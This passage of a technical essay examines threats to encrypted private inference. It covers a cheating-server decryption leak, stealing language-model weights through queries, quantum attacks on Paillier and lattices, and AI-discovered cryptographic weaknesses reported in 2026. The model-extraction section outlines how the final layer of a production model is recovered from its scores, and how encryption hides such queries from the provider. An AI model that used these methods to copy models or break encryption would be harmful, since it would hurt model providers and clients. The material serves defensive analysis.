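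Exact schemes such as TFHE round the noise away, which removes this leak as long as decryption practically never fails. They are still exposed to a cheating server that learns what the client decrypts. With the toy TFHE key, the server could return 0 followed by 32, 0, 0 instead of an answer. This decrypts to 32 if the first key bit is 1 and to 0 otherwise, so the client's reaction reveals the bit.

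### Copying a model through its answers

No answer stops a client from learning about the model through its predictions, because the definition of security allows it.

Exact copying is possible for small networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a network with 100,000 weights from about three million queries. For large language models, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a single layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens from a hidden vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, so all the lists of scores a client collects lie in a space of only a thousand dimensions. By measuring that space, the client can learn the model's width and its last weight matrix, up to a change of coordinates. For two of OpenAI's older models, the queries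 cost less than 20 dollars.

An encrypted chatbot that returns all its scores, so that the client can choose the next token, would make model extraction easy, whereas Bel-0 returns only the chosen tokens. But encryption weakens the provider's other defences, because a provider that sees only ciphertexts can't look for the odd, systematic queries that extraction requires. It can still count queries and raise the price, but it can't tell which clients are trying to copy the model.

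### Paillier and quantum computers

Paillier encryption is secure only while nobody can factor $n$, and a large quantum computer could. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm that factors $n$ by finding how often the powers of a smaller number repeat modulo $n$. The powers of 2 modulo 35, for example, return to 1 after 12 steps. After half as many steps, the power is $2^6 = 64$, which is 29 modulo 35. The numbers on either side of 29 reveal the factors of 35, since 28 is divisible by 7 and 30 is divisible by 5. Here 12 is also the private key $\lambda$. Ordinary computers take far too long to find the repetition when $n$ has 2,048 bits.

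Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, reports that in October 2026 the quantum-computing company Alice & Bob estimated that a quantum computer with 22,593 cat qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in three days. Cat qubits suppress one of the two basic kinds of error, so the machine needs less error correction. An RSA modulus is a product of two primes, like Paillier's $n$, so the estimate also applies to a Paillier key of the same length.

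Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to break Paillier. Recht (2026) points out in *Cryptopocalypse* that the world still uses RSA 32 years after Shor's algorithm, and says that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with a quantum computer. This is a good reason to doubt any predicted date for such a machine, but a weaker reason to use Paillier for data that must stay secret for decades.

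A longer key would help little, because Shor's algorithm slows down only moderately as $n$ grows. Changing to another scheme of the same type wouldn't help at all. *General Impossibility of Group Homomorphic Encryption in the Quantum World* (Armknecht, Gagliardoni and colleagues, 2014) proves this for every scheme in which ciphertexts form a commutative group and combining two of them combines the messages exactly, without noise.

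In such a scheme, combining two encryptions of zero gives another, so the encryptions of zero form a closed set within the ciphertexts. An attacker can encrypt zero often enough to generate the whole set, and a quantum computer can count its members. With the toy key there are 24. The attacker then adds the ciphertext being tested to the set and counts everything the enlarged set generates. If the ciphertext encrypts 0, the count stays at 24. If it is 683, which encrypts 3, the count rises to 840. To test whether a ciphertext encrypts 5, the attacker first subtracts 5 under encryption.

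Lattice encryption avoids the quantum attack on Paillier because its ciphertexts contain noise. Adding many encryptions of zero eventually produces a ciphertext that no longer decrypts to zero, so the set of encryptions of zero isn't closed under addition. A quantum-safe replacement for Paillier must therefore accept noise or depart from exact group structure in some other way. Breaking Paillier also breaks everything built on it, including nested ciphertexts and the homomorphic secret sharing of Orlandi, Scholl and Yakoubov.

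### Why recorded ciphertexts matter

An attacker can collect encrypted information now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. In its advisory of 2 December 2026, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already doing this. A White House order of 23 June had given a similar warning, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

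Someone who collects ciphertexts to decrypt later usually has to tap a cable. In private inference, the client sends every ciphertext to the provider, the party it is hiding its data from. The provider can keep them, as can a court or an intruder who gets into its storage. A patient's scan may still be sensitive in 30 years, and a genome will be sensitive for the patient's children. Switching to a better scheme later would not protect the ciphertexts the client has already sent.

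A client can limit the harm by changing keys often, because each factorisation opens only what was sent under one $n$. At three days per factorisation, a machine of the kind Alice & Bob describe could break about 120 keys a year. The provider's weights are better protected, because re-randomising a Paillier result makes its random factor independent of the weights, so even someone with unlimited computing power learns only the sum.

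The two-server systems also do well here. A single additive share is a random number, so no computer can extract a secret from it. The risk is that someone records the traffic to both servers, later breaks the encryption on both connections, and obtains both shares.

### The lattice result of 30 November 2026

Lattice schemes were supposed to be the quantum-safe alternative, and there had already been false alarms about them when Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm against learning with errors in April 2024. Eight days later, two researchers independently found a mistake in it, according to *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, still thought it significant because it showed how much there was to discover, while Craig Gentry was less impressed because the attack didn't work. Simon later made another such claim, but Gupte,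 Ragavan and Zhandry proved that an algorithm of that design can't be both correct and subexponential. They published a machine-checkable version of the proof, according to *Quantum Security & PQC*.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, that works on certain structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, published its verdict the same day. Anthropic had shown its results to members of the group two weeks earlier.

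Ring-LWE and Module-LWE use structured lattices of different shapes. In Ring-LWE, the secret is one polynomial with $n$ coefficients, where $n$ is the ring degree. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) defines the Module-LWE secret as a list of $k$ such polynomials, where $k$ is the rank. ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, has a degree of 256 and ranks from 2 to 4.

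CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}.$$

For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, slower than any polynomial but far faster than the exponential time of the best earlier attacks. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the new attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of the signature standard ML-DSA, a scale CIRG calls "galactic". Existing attacks on these standards need vastly less computation, though they are also far out of reach. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

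CIRG explains that the new attack's advantage grows with the ring degree at a fixed rank, whereas ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping the degree at 256. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but it is not yet known whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break systems in actual use.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist, first wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he added that the constants make the attack impractical, but that constants often improve. After reading the paper, he noted that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. In an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part.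 Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic itself has lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards.

### What follows for homomorphic encryption

CIRG's cost estimate and Ryan's (2026) *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* both cover NIST's standards, and neither mentions homomorphic encryption. Ryan writes that the standards' degrees of 256 to 1,024 are much smaller than the attack requires. The claims below about CKKS and TFHE are therefore inferences.

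Homomorphic schemes have the shape that the new attack likes best. Most use rank 1, the lowest there is, and large degrees, typically 2,048 for TFHE and up to 65,536 for CKKS. But a large degree doesn't make the attack cheap. It makes the attack more expensive, only much more slowly than people had thought. To compare the schemes, one can write the running time as 2 to the power of some constant times $k^a(\log_2 n)^2$, where CIRG's formula leaves $a$ open:

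| Scheme | Degree | Rank | Exponent if $a=1$ | If $a=2$ | If $a=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM, smallest version | 256 | 2 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| TFHE | 2,048 | 1 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| CKKS | 65,536 | 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 |

CKKS is harder to attack than ML-KEM if the rank has a small effect, and easier if it has a large one. TFHE has the smallest exponent in either case. If the constant is the same for all three and $a = 3$, an exponent above 1,000 for ML-KEM would mean exponents above 500 for CKKS and above 236 for TFHE, and those attacks would still be out of reach. A larger $a$ would lower the CKKS and TFHE exponents further. This scaling is rough, and a real estimate needs the details of the algorithm.

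One of those details is the modulus, which Ryan lists, along with the size of the noise, among the things that have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds. CKKS needs a huge modulus, up to about 1,700 bits, and very small noise. While Chen's algorithm still seemed correct, the cryptographer Nigel Smart examined its consequences for homomorphic encryption in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. He concluded that it should apply to BGV, a close relative of CKKS, but would have to improve quite a bit to apply to TFHE, according to *The Paper*, a discussion on the forum of the OpenFHE library. Nobody has shown that the same is true of Anthropic's algorithm, but it is the obvious thing to check first.

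The more lasting problem is that designers normally respond to better attacks on Ring-LWE by raising the degree, which helps much less against the new attack. Doubling the degree at the same modulus roughly doubles the number of bits of security against the older attacks. Against the new one, going from 32,768 to 65,536 raises $(\log_2 n)^2$ by only 14%, from 225 to 256. Raising the rank would be a better defence, but a rank-2 ciphertext has three polynomials instead of two, and the evaluation keys grow by a larger factor.

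The other option is unstructured lattices, which Aaronson prefers. They require larger keys for ordinary encryption, but the increase in size is much larger for private inference, because an unpacked ciphertext needs thousands of random numbers for every value. The 224-by-224 image that takes up 4.1 MB in packed form would occupy 8.4 GB of the server's memory at the same dimension, although the client could send most of it as a short seed.

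CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. For a single weighted sum, a client could split each input into two additive shares and encrypt one under Paillier and the other under a lattice scheme. The server applies its weights to both sets of ciphertexts, and the client adds the two decrypted results. This works because a weighted sum is affine. The method fails at the first product of two hidden values, so it can't protect a network that the server evaluates alone.

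#### Shortcuts in the keys

CKKS systems often rely on a second assumption, that a sparse key is safe. The unwanted multiple that the server must remove during a refresh is smaller if most of the key's coefficients are 0. Wenger and colleagues mention proposals for keys with only 64 nonzero coefficients out of 16,384.

They also tested attacks using ordinary computers. At ML-KEM's dimensions, they recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours, while an established attack found nothing in over 1,100 hours. Real secrets are far less sparse, so the experiment does not break any system in use. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and new benchmarks for sparse LWE* (2025) later proved that the most successful of the newer methods is an instance of an attack published in 2017. This is mildly good news because designers already allow for the older attack.

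A theoretical result also suggests this. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, describes an attack on Ring-LWE with keys of zeros and ones that runs on an ordinary computer. The attack builds on recent work that overturned a long-standing conjecture about how hard logic problems are. Asymptotically, it is slightly faster than exponential time, but it would overtake known methods only at astronomical sizes.

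### The weaknesses that the labs haven't named

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies name no affected scheme. They say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They are restricting access to the details and bringing forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

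Outsiders have been guessing at the missing details. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, thinks that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed, and that RSA might be fine for now. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the government announced no leap in quantum hardware. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

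Nobody in this exchange mentions Paillier. If the weakness concerns factoring, it affects Paillier as much as RSA. If it concerns only elliptic curves, Paillier is unaffected, but other parts of private inference may not be. The few oblivious transfers that joint protocols extend into millions usually rely on elliptic curves. Someone who recorded a session could then recover the client's choices in those first transfers, and from them much of what followed. Intel and AMD enclaves also sign their attestation evidence with elliptic-curve keys. A forger would have to act while a client is connecting, so forged evidence would not expose old sessions, but a client could no longer be sure that a new one ends in a real enclave. Replacing those signatures may require new chips. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's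 warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.
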